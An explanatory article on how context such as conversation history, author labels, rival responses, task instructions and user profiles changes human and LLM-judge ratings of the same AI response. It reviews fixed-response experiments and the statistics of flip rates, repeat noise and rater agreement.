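# How Context Changes Ratings of the Same AI Response

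## What a rater sees besides the response

A rating of an AI response is a label that a person or a computer program gives it, such as "helpful", "harmful", 7 out of 10, or "better than the other one". AI developers collect many such labels to train and compare their models. The rater rarely sees the response alone. It comes with a question and a set of instructions, and it may also come with a second response or the name of the model that wrote it. Changing any of these can change the label even when the response stays the same. The response is the single piece of output that the rater judges, the transcript is the whole recorded exchange that contains it, and the context is everything the rater sees or learns apart from the response.

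### Raters, ratings and their uses

Paid annotators do much of the rating, working through batches of responses under written guidelines. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and often also rate how far the attempt succeeded, so they judge an exchange they took part in. The third kind of rater is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. LLM judges are cheap and fast, and there are many to choose from. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them from nine providers.

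A rater can score or label one response on its own (a single rating) or choose the better of two responses shown together (a pairwise comparison). The two formats do not always give the same result. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two LLM judges rate pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times in each format. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When the judges saw the same answers side by side, they still picked winners. A second response is therefore part of the context, and its presence prompts the rater to look for a difference.

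The main uses of the labels are training, safety benchmarks and leaderboards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to score well with the reward model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes a common design for safety benchmarks, in which an LLM judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". The benchmark's users treat that verdict as the truth. Leaderboards rank models by their average score or by how often their responses beat those of a reference model.

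A leaderboard needs only the average to be right, and even an influence that shifted every model's score equally would not change the ranking. A reward model learns from the individual labels, and a safety reviewer acts on them one at a time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) distinguishes uses that depend on the average from uses that depend on single verdicts. The distinction is a hypothesis about where unstable verdicts would do damage, and Yorke did not test it.

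### The parts of the context

Six parts of the context recur in the experiments:

- The system prompt of the rated model, meaning the standing instructions that its developer or operator wrote before the conversation began. A refusal reads differently to someone who knows that the operator had forbidden the topic.
- The earlier turns of the conversation, including the question that the response answers.
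- Any rival response on display, and the side of the screen on which each one stands.
- The items that the rater judged earlier in the session. An earlier score or example that pulls later ratings towards it is an anchor.
- An author label, which is a statement, true or false, of who or what wrote the response.
- The task instructions: the criteria, the scale, the definition of "harmful", and anything about what the ratings are for. For an LLM judge these sit in the judge's own prompt, which is easy to confuse with the system prompt of the model under judgement.

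The task designer decides how much of this a rater sees. In MT-Bench, for instance, LLM judges score models on 80 two-turn questions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) scored each turn in isolation, so when the second turn was a request like "revise your previous answer", the judge saw the revision but not the original answer. Ayyagari considers these second-turn items less well specified and reports the first-turn results separately.

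### Holding the response fixed

The effect of context is hard to measure from ordinary rating data because the context and the response change together. If responses in long conversations get lower scores, raters may be harsher on long conversations, or models may write worse responses in them. A fixed-response experiment separates these explanations by keeping the response the same, word for word, and changing only the context.

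In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four versions of the judge's system prompt. The responses, which were fixed before judging began, were a mix of plainly safe answers, refusals, subtly harmful answers and overtly harmful ones. One version of the prompt was neutral. Each of the others added a short notice about what the scores would lead to: retraining for models with low scores, permanent removal for models with low scores, or release to millions of users for models with high scores. Because the judges labelled the same responses under every version, differences between responses can't explain changes in the labels.

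The contexts in such a design must differ in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. The added notices also announce a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision, which the neutral prompt does not mention, so a judge might react to the word "safety" rather than to the stakes. An extra condition with an irrelevant notice of similar length would help to separate these effects. Weng and colleagues ran a similar condition by adding version tags and audit dates to a policy.

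Two numbers summarise the result of a fixed-response experiment. Write $y_i(c)$ for the label of response $i$ in context $c$, with 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful", and let there be $N$ responses. The rating shift from context $c$ to context $c'$ is the average change:

$$\text{rating shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i(c') - y_i(c)\,\right]$$

The same formula serves for scores on a scale. The flip rate is the share of responses whose label differs between the two contexts, in either direction:

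$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i(c') \neq y_i(c)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For yes-or-no labels, if a share $u$ of the responses goes from "not harmful" to "harmful" and a share $d$ goes the other way, the rating shift is $u - d$ and the flip rate is $u + d$. A context that flips 150 labels in each direction among 1,000 responses has a flip rate of 30% and a rating shift of zero. Judgments can also flip in nearly equal numbers in each direction when nothing changes. When Yorke ran the same LLM judge twice on 500 fixed pairs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in one direction and 49 in the other, and the overall score moved by about one point out of a hundred.

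Yorke's rerun also shows why both numbers need to be compared with repeat noise, the change in ratings when the same rater sees the same item again in the same context. LLM judges have repeat noise even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Ayyagari found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed on identical reruns, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Human ratings vary too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who saw the same pair again after a delay, with the order reversed, gave ratings that were close but not identical to their first, within one point on a five-point scale.

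Suppose a rater labels 1,000 responses in context A and again in context B, and 120 labels differ, a flip rate of 12%. Suppose also that repeating the labeling in the same context, whether A or B, changes 90 labels, or 9%. Three quarters of the flips would then have occurred without a change of context, so it would be wrong to attribute all 12% to context. The excess is 3 percentage points. Even with 1,000 responses, this estimate is uncertain. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points.

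Nor does it follow that the context changed the labels of 30 particular responses. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the rater calls response $i$ harmful in context A, and $q_i$ the probability in context B. Two independent readings in A disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and two in B with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. One reading in each context gives a disagreement with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$. Subtract the average of the two repeat rates from this last figure and the remainder is

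$$(p_i - q_i)^2$$

so the excess flip rate is the average squared change in the probability of the label. An excess of 3 points could come from 30 responses whose label reverses completely. It could equally come from a change of about 17 percentage points in the probability for every one of the 1,000. One pair of readings per response cannot tell these apart; many repeats of each response in each context could.

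Because of the squaring, a context that makes every response 5 points more likely to get the label "harmful" shifts the ratings by 5 points but adds only a quarter of a point to the flip rate, too little to detect in an ordinary experiment. A context that pushes some responses up and others down can raise the flip rate noticeably with little rating shift. The excess flip rate alone also doesn't show the direction of the shift. Of the 120 flips in the example, 60 may go each way, for a shift of zero, or 75 may go towards "harmful" and 45 away from it, for a shift of 3 points.

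The measured effect of context also depends on which repeat noise is subtracted. Yorke subtracts the average repeat noise of both contexts, as in the derivation above. Weng and colleagues subtract only that of the original context, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a rater is evenly split on a response in context A and always calls it harmful in context B. Labels differ between the contexts half the time, but repeated labels in A also differ half the time, so subtracting only A's repeat noise gives an excess of zero. Subtracting the average for both contexts gives 25 points. Both methods assume that the readings are independent, which is doubtful for people. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it makes repeat noise look smaller than it is and the effect of context look larger.

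Published flip rates also need careful comparison because papers define the term differently. Yagubyan uses it for the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict. By that definition, a judge that prefers the same response in 90 of 100 runs has a flip rate of 10%, but the rate is about 18% if it measures how often two runs disagree. Where ties are possible, Yorke and Ayyagari both count a change from a win to a tie as a flip, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the judge often switched its preference from one response to the other.

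Gupta and colleagues took one judgement from each judge for each response and condition, so they can't measure repeat noise. This noise makes their main result, a rating shift, less certain but doesn't bias it, because random changes go in both directions and cancel on average. A flip rate from the same data would be much harder to interpret, especially for the judge they ran with some randomness switched on.

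Low repeat noise does not rule out context effects. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever response comes first. It would repeat itself perfectly but have the largest possible position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it is displayed.

### When a changed rating is an error

None of these measures can show whether a rater who changes a label has made a mistake, because that depends on how the context relates to the response.

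Some context changes what the response means or does. "Yes, that is fine" is sound advice for most adults who ask "Can I take ordinary doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen on the same day?", but it could lead to a dangerous bleed if the question is "I missed yesterday's warfarin, can I take a double dose today?" A rater should label the two differently, so a flip rate of zero would be an error in cases like this.

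Other context, such as a label naming the response's author, is indirect evidence of quality. If one model is usually right about medicines and another is often wrong, knowing which one wrote the response gives a rater some reason to expect it to be right or wrong, even though the label doesn't change what the response says or what would happen to someone who followed it.

Some context carries no information about a response's quality. Its position on the left or right of the screen is one example, provided that someone has shuffled the order. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order in RewardBench, a collection of response pairs, because it placed every human-preferred response first. Otherwise, a judge that simply favoured the first response would have scored very well.

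One way to tell the three apart is to imagine a rater with unlimited knowledge and time, who can check every claim in the response. That rater would still need the user's question, but would no longer need the author label, because they could check directly whatever it hinted at. Screen position doesn't help any rater judge the response.

Task instructions fall into more than one of these groups. Labels should change if a new policy defines "unsafe" more strictly, but not if it only rewords the old one. Weng and colleagues check that a judge's verdicts stay the same when a policy is reworded, for example by moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the front, and that they shift in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. The second check is necessary because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first. Ghafouri and colleagues draw a similar line for human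 annotators. If a person weighs legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next, the variation is a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. A model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation.

### Is it rational to use an author label?

Author labels are the disputed case, because a rater who uses one may be reasoning well. Raters are often unsure how good a response is, and it then makes sense for them to combine their own impression with what they know about the source. For example, an annotator with ten minutes and no medical training cannot fully check an answer about drug interactions.

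The textbook rule for combining them makes the argument exact. Suppose that the quality of an author's responses varies around a known average $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, that the rater's impression $x$ of a response is off by a random error with standard deviation $e$, and that both follow a normal distribution. The best estimate of the response's quality is then

$$w\,x + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

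If $s$ is 1 point on a ten-point scale and $e$ is 2 points, $w$ is 0.2. A response that strikes the rater as a 7 should then get 7.8 if its author averages 8, and 6.2 if its author averages 6. The two ratings of the same text differ by 1.6 points, though the rater has made no error in reasoning. If the rater can check the response well, with $e$ at half a point, the gap shrinks to 0.4. If this defence is right, an author label should have a large effect where responses are hard to check and a small one where they are easy to check. It would be hard to defend raters this way if a label changed their ratings just as much on simple arithmetic.

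This also limits what an experiment with false labels can prove. If ratings change with the label, raters are using it. Judging whether they give it too much weight requires some idea of how good the named authors really are and how well the raters can check the response themselves.

The reply to the argument is that the best guess about a response differs from the best measurement of it. If a developer whose models have a reputation of 6 releases a new one whose responses truly average 8, raters who follow the rule above with $w$ at 0.2 will give it 6.4 on average. Hiring a thousand more raters would not fix this, because averaging cancels their separate reading errors but not the effect of the reputation they share. The leaderboard then mostly reflects what people believed before the new model came out. If the next round of raters judges the developer's reputation from that leaderboard,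 the score rises only to about 6.7, because the old reputation is still being counted as new evidence.

When an author's name sways annotators, a reward model trained on their ratings may be given only the text, without the name. It can then reproduce their preference for a respected author only through features that distinguish that author's writing, such as layout or tone, so it may learn to reward those features.

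Whether raters should see who wrote a response depends largely on what the rating is for. Someone deciding whether to act on a single piece of medical advice should care who gave it. For reward models, safety benchmarks and leaderboards, the case for hiding the author seems stronger. People who use the scores can combine them with the author's track record later, but if the raters knew the author, users can't remove the effect of reputation because they don't know how large it was.

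## Experiments that show or hide the conversation

Earlier turns of the conversation are the most legitimate reason for context to change a rating, because they often contain the request that the response has to answer. A rater who hasn't read them cannot tell whether "Try the second one instead" is excellent advice or useless. Designers of rating tasks often cut those messages anyway, because long transcripts are slow to read and tire annotators.

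### Film recommendations with and without the dialogue

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how cutting the earlier conversation affects ratings by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They took responses from 40 dialogues in the ReDial dataset, in which one person asks for a film and another recommends one, so a person wrote each "system" response. In the no-context condition, workers saw only the latest exchange. The partial condition added three earlier messages and the full condition added seven. Three workers rated each response in each condition.

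The workers rated relevance and usefulness in separate tasks. For relevance, they answered yes or no to whether the recommended film met the user's stated preferences. For usefulness, they rated on a three-point scale how well the response served the user's need. Only the usefulness raters saw the message the user sent after the response.

Workers gave higher ratings on both criteria when they couldn't see the earlier dialogue. Siro and colleagues attribute this to workers having no grounds for marking a film down when they don't know what the user wanted. If workers see only a request for "something similar", almost any film might qualify. This leniency would probably most help models that forget what the user said five messages ago, because workers can see those mistakes only in the longer dialogue.

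Siro and colleagues also measured inter-rater agreement, meaning how often raters give the same label. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last three rows of the table come from a second phase of the study, in which a short text replaced the earlier dialogue.

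| Context added to the latest exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as raters saw more dialogue. Users in ReDial mostly state their preferences early, so a longer excerpt is more likely to include the preferences raters need to judge relevance. Usefulness raters had better evidence even with little history, because the user often says in the next message whether the suggestion was welcome. More history could conflict with that message. In some dialogues, the recommender repeats a film the user has already seen, and the user replies that they will watch it. One rater may go by the history and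 another by the reply.

The fall from 0.68 to 0.56 could also be chance. With 40 responses, the kappa for one pair of raters has a standard error of a little over 0.1, and averaging over the three pairs only partly reduces this. Siro and colleagues' significance tests show that raters in each condition agreed more than they would by chance, but not whether agreement differed between conditions. The steady rise for relevance is somewhat better evidence, but kappa also depends on how evenly the labels are split. Two raters who agree on 80% of responses have a kappa of 0.6 if each calls half of them relevant, but only 0.375 if each calls 80% relevant. The positive ratings in the no-context condition would therefore lower kappa even if workers agreed just as often.

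Between the no-context and full conditions, 39% of relevance labels and 85% of usefulness labels changed. Some of these changes are noise that would appear even if the context stayed the same, but the study did not measure how much. As a rough guide, ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same stored pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Noise on that scale could account for much of the 39%, though a pairwise choice by one person is a different task from a yes-or-no label by crowdworkers. Noise is a less likely explanation for the usefulness labels, because labels spread evenly and at random over three options would still match a third of the time. A match of only 15% suggests that the ratings moved in a consistent direction.

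### Replacing the dialogue with something shorter

Raters might need only a few facts from the dialogue, so the second phase tried three substitutes for reading it. The simplest was the user's first request, which a program found by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a summary of the dialogue and a statement of what the user wanted.

Raters agreed most on both criteria when they saw the first request, even more than when they saw the full dialogue. This is probably largely because users in the ReDial dataset tend to keep one preference throughout. In a conversation where the user changes their mind, the first request would be out of date, and raters who relied on it might agree on the wrong label. Showing the statement of need produced no more agreement on relevance than showing nothing, and less agreement on usefulness. Some workers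 complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions.

Workers who saw the first request often agreed on a usefulness label, but Siro and colleagues caution that this label may not have been the most accurate, because labels based on the summary more often matched those based on the other short substitutes. The study had no ratings from the original users that could show which labels were most accurate.

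### The user's next message

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) describes a companion experiment that varied only whether raters saw the user's reply to the response. Crowdworkers and an LLM judge (GPT-3.5) rated 100 ReDial responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers' median usefulness score fell from 70 without the reply to 56 with it. Often the recommended film fitted the request, but the reply showed that the user had already watched it or disliked something about it. The LLM judge gave lower usefulness scores than the workers in both conditions, and its average did not change significantly.

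The user's reply should affect ratings of usefulness, because it is evidence of what the user needed. It shouldn't affect ratings of relevance, which the workers' instructions defined as whether a film fits the request. Yet some workers gave high relevance scores to films that didn't fit the request because the user accepted them, and low scores to films that did fit because the user turned them down. The average relevance score did not change significantly, but agreement on relevance dropped from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.57. Showing raters the same transcript for every criterion can therefore improve ratings on one criterion and distort them on another.

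### Supplying context that the user left out

In ReDial, the missing information is in the dialogue, but many questions to chatbots arrive with no dialogue. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to evaluate language models. Three LLMs all judged that 1,881 of these queries needed more context. The researchers then had LLMs invent that context as follow-up questions with answers, about nine per query. For the coffee query, one might be "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes".

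One experiment compared pairs of models from 2024 on queries with invented context, in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the models saw it too and wrote new responses. Only the comparison between the first two settings holds the responses fixed.

With the responses fixed, context raised agreement among LLM judges by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, and agreement among people by 3 to 5 points. Only the LLM judges' gains were statistically significant, partly because the human sample was small, at 100 queries per pair and setting. People's agreement rose significantly only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the third setting, where the responses had changed.

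These percentages make agreement look higher than it was. For each query, Malaviya and colleagues took the most common verdict and counted the share of raters who gave it. Three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75% on this measure, or about 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. The study's human raters scored between 66% and 71% without context, so they may have agreed little more than chance would predict. Five judges choosing between two responses at random would average 69%, so the figures for three people and five LLM judges can't be compared directly.

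Human raters who saw the context also had to check whether each response met each of the invented requirements before giving their overall preference. Their modest gain may come partly from this checklist. When explaining their verdicts, both human and automated raters with context mentioned surface features such as style and length less often.

The study's best-known result is that context can reverse which model wins. The table gives the percentage of queries that the first and second model in each pair won. The rest were ties.

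| Models compared | Raters | No context | Only raters see context | Models see it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

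When only the raters saw the context, the LLM judges reversed two of the three rankings and turned a near tie into a ten-point lead, while the human raters reversed none. Two of the human rankings reversed in the third setting, but the models had written different responses for that setting.

The three settings make it possible to separate the two causes. Let $W(g, r)$ be a model's win rate, where $g$ is 1 if the models saw the context and $r$ is 1 if the raters did. Then

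$$W(1,1) - W(0,0) = \left[W(0,1) - W(0,0)\right] + \left[W(1,1) - W(0,1)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect on the raters with the responses fixed, and the second is the effect of the new responses. GPT-4o's win rate among LLM judges rose by 29 points in all, about half from each effect. Among people it rose by 12.5 points, of which only 0.6 came from the effect on the raters. The human figures are based on fewer than 100 queries each and are uncertain by several points. Even so, they provide little evidence that context alone reversed people's preferences.

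### When earlier turns change the response

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which used the opposite design, shows that the second bracket can be large. It kept the rater's context the same and varied what the answering model saw. For each of 180 conversations, the model answered the user's final message once with all the earlier turns and once without them. An LLM judge that always saw the whole conversation then compared the two answers. It looked for differences that could change what the user does, such as a different recommendation or a broken constraint, and ignored differences in wording or detail.

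By that test, the answers differed in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 34% to 56%), after weighting to match the conversations Tannenbaum sampled from. The answers written with the full conversation also scored higher for satisfying the request, 3.80 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The model wrote only one answer per condition, so the 44.7% includes any differences that would appear if it answered the same prompt twice.

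A study that generates fresh answers for each condition therefore mixes this effect with any change in the raters. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. LLM judges taking the viewpoint of a beginner programmer preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on standard coding prompts, 6% on prompts rewritten without personalisation, and 77% on prompts rewritten to suit a beginner. Both the responses and the prompt the judge saw had changed, so the 77% cannot be attributed to either alone.

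Recent studies in which people rate fixed responses tend to vary something other than the conversation. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, people compared the same pairs of responses containing advertising with and without a label marking the advertising, and saw the conversation in both cases. The same design would work for earlier turns. Raters would be randomly assigned to see different amounts of the conversation, and some would repeat the task with the context unchanged.

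### Agreement and accuracy

Higher agreement among raters is often a sign of better ratings, and Siro and colleagues and Malaviya and colleagues both treat it as one, but raters can also agree on a wrong rating. Suppose a response recommends *The Notebook* to a user who said five messages earlier that they had already seen it. Three raters who see only the last exchange may all wrongly call the response useful. If they then read the whole dialogue and two of them notice the problem, agreement falls but accuracy rises from zero to two thirds.

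Context can also make raters agree on a wrong answer. A summary that wrongly says the user wants a comedy would do this, and an anchor can too, by pulling every score towards one number. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), however, showing LLM judges other people's annotations raised both their agreement and their match with carefully checked labels. Invented context can also narrow the question. Raters who know that the coffee drinker has hypertension may agree more than raters who don't because the narrower question is easier, which doesn't make the earlier verdicts wrong for coffee drinkers in general.

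The experiment with the user's next message is the best evidence that agreement among raters and correlation with an outside standard can move in opposite directions, because it compared the ratings with two experts' judgements of how satisfied the user was. When crowdworkers saw the next message, their agreement on usefulness fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.56, but the correlation of their usefulness scores with the experts' judgements rose from 0.55 to 0.66. The LLM judge's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.41. For relevance, the workers' agreement and correlation both fell. With 100 responses, a rise of 0.11 is suggestive at most, and the experts, like the crowdworkers, were not the users themselves.

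An older machine translation study supports this result. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news, either as single sentences or as whole articles. Leaving out ties, they judged that the human version better conveyed the meaning in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons and 104 of 178 article comparisons. Only the preference in the article comparisons was statistically significant. The translators agreed poorly throughout, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32, but the whole articles exposed real errors that were invisible in single sentences. For example, the machine gave one app three different names within an article, and each name looked fine by itself. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found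 that showing the whole document could increase the time needed to rate each segment by as much as 68%.

Planted errors give a more direct measure of accuracy, because the researcher knows the right answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good responses, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each response with and without simulated user feedback. In 205 cases where a strong model fixed the error only with the feedback, an LLM judge that saw the query but not the feedback preferred the corrected response 54.6% of the time. With a weaker model's revisions, the figure was 80.9%. On real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. In both settings an LLM decided which revisions had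 solved the problem. Its decisions matched human annotation well for the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but only weakly for the real conversations (kappa 0.24), which makes the real-conversation figures less reliable.

Outsiders who read a whole conversation may still rate satisfaction differently from the user, whose own rating is the natural standard. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read 100 transcripts and rated them from the user's perspective. The sample had 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average was 3. The annotators' average was 2.7, apparently because they applied stricter criteria. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that ratings of usefulness and satisfaction from transcripts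 were moderately reliable, but that ratings on many of the separate criteria reflected a single overall impression. Raters who share that impression can therefore agree on a criterion they have hardly judged.

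## Experiments on harm and safety labels

The usefulness of a film recommendation depends on what the user has said, but whether a response is harmful can also depend on facts that never come up in the conversation, such as the user's health or reason for asking. Before chatbots became popular, researchers used comments people had written online to study how context affects harm labels.

### Online comments with and without the comment before

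Many websites use software to detect toxic comments, and most of the public datasets for training it came from raters who saw each comment alone. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested whether context changes these ratings, using 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, while a separate group also saw the title of the discussion and the previous comment in the thread. Three workers from each group judged whether each comment was toxic, and the researchers rounded each group's average to a yes-or-no label.

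The workers who saw no context labelled 11 comments toxic, and those who saw the parent comment labelled 16. Nine comments gained the label and four lost it, for a flip rate of 5.2% and a rating shift of 2 percentage points. The flip rate is low mainly because both groups labelled nearly all the comments non-toxic. The two groups agreed on only seven of the 20 comments that at least one of them called toxic.

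Some of that disagreement is surely noise, because the groups were different people, and two groups of three who saw the same thing would also differ on borderline comments. The direction of the change is uncertain too. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. A larger sample gives better evidence on direction. Workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and another 10,000 with it, and the share of toxic labels was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it. Because the two sets contained different comments, they can't show how often context changes a comment's label. But the researchers drew both sets at random from the same source, so differences between the comments should largely cancel out.

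In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. Ten raters had already labelled each post without seeing the parent post it replied to. Xenos and colleagues showed each post with its parent to five new raters, then compared the share of each group that found the post toxic. The share was the same for 66.1% of posts, lower with the parent for 24.3% and higher for 9.6%.

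In one published example, about 37% of the raters who saw the post "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" alone called it toxic, compared with 80% of those who also saw the parent post, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable". By itself the reply could be friendly teasing, but after the parent post it looks like one side of a quarrel. In another example, the share fell from 70% to zero when raters saw the parent post. The writer accuses someone of "innate bigotry and racism", which looks like a plain insult on its own. The writer of the parent post had complained that people who ruined the environment in their own country are now coming to do the same here. That complaint gives a reason for the accusation but doesn't make it less harsh, so whether it makes the reply less toxic depends on the definition of toxic.

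These totals are weaker evidence about context than they seem, because the two panels differed in size. Suppose context has no effect and every rater has a 3% chance of calling any post toxic. A panel of ten then has a 26% chance of at least one "toxic" vote, and a panel of five has a 14% chance. As a result, 63.7% of the scores would match, 22.6% would be lower in the panel of five and 13.7% would be higher. Real posts vary much more than this, so the calculation doesn't estimate the true effect, but it does show that a count of rises and falls is weak evidence that context made raters more lenient. The panels also came from different pools of raters at different times, and their standards may have differed.

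After conversion to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of posts kept the same label with and without context. The 5.3% that changed is close to the share in the earlier Wikipedia study. Xenos and colleagues found fewer toxic labels with context and say the earlier study did too, but it reported more.

Automatic detectors gained little from context in either study. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and found no evidence that it helped. Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. Adding the parent post clearly reduced its errors only on posts whose human scores had changed by at least 20 percentage points. Such posts are rare, so the benefit disappears in an average over all posts.

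Raters may not read the context they are shown. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing more of the thread, workers started to ignore the earlier comments altogether. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment, and also asked workers whether it was less toxic than the comment being rated, more toxic or equally toxic.

### A harmful-looking request in two situations

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chatbot should help with requests that look harmful. They took 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of potentially unsafe requests, and wrote two contexts for each, one that made it safe to answer and one that made it unsafe. The contexts follow the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who shares it, with whom and in what setting. About 21 crowdworkers labelled each of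 the 900 combinations of request and context.

One such query is how to impersonate a public figure on social media. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark adapts the safe contexts from CASE-Bench, gives the user a harmless purpose, a course in social media marketing. Someone planning to defraud the public figure's fans could type the same query.

The workers in CASE-Bench labelled a query together with a context, but saw no response. Sun and colleagues write in their lay summary that people judge the safety of "a response" differently in different situations, but the experiment holds the query fixed and measures whether people think it is safe to answer. An actual response could get a different label. For example, a refusal would be harmless even in the unsafe context, and an answer with far more detail than a marketing student needs might be harmful even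 in the safe one.

Sun and colleagues call the influence of context substantial and report a p-value below 0.0001, but that p-value doesn't show how large the influence was. With roughly 9,450 labels for each kind of context, a difference of only 3 percentage points would reach that p-value if the labels were independent.

Seven LLMs judged the same items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, their labels matched the majority of the human raters on between 78% of items (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). How much these judges used the context depends on how often the human majority changed its mind. A judge that ignored the context would give a query the same label both times. If the majority label differs between the two contexts for a share $f$ of the queries, that judge gets exactly one of the two labels right for each of those queries, so its score can be no higher than

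$$1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

A judge that ignored context could score as high as 80% if people reversed their label for 40% of the queries, but only close to 50% if they reversed it for nearly all of them. In the second case, even the lowest of the seven scores would show that the judge used the context heavily. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between the commercial models' judgements and human judgements, particularly in safe contexts, where people thought it was fine to answer.

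### The same advice for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, held the response fixed. They wrote 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, such as how to lose weight without a gym, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for an unspecified user and again for users with profiles. Each profile listed 14 facts, such as age, income, debts and health, and the profiles covered three levels of vulnerability. The table shows scores averaged over the three models.

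| What the judge knew about the user | Financial advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.86 | 5.04 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.57 | 5.27 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| High vulnerability | 3.04 | 2.91 |

For highly vulnerable users, the safety score for the same advice fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The drop was between 1.8 and 2.2 points for every model in both domains. For users with low vulnerability, scores rose slightly.

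However, the instructions changed along with the context. When given a profile, the judge could score a response one point lower than the scoring rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, or one point higher if the user's vulnerability was low. If the judge always took the point off, this rule would explain about half of the drop. The judge also had to explain how the user's finances, family, health and education each affected the risk, which may have led it to find more problems. A fairer comparison would keep the instructions identical and replace the profile with details irrelevant to the advice.

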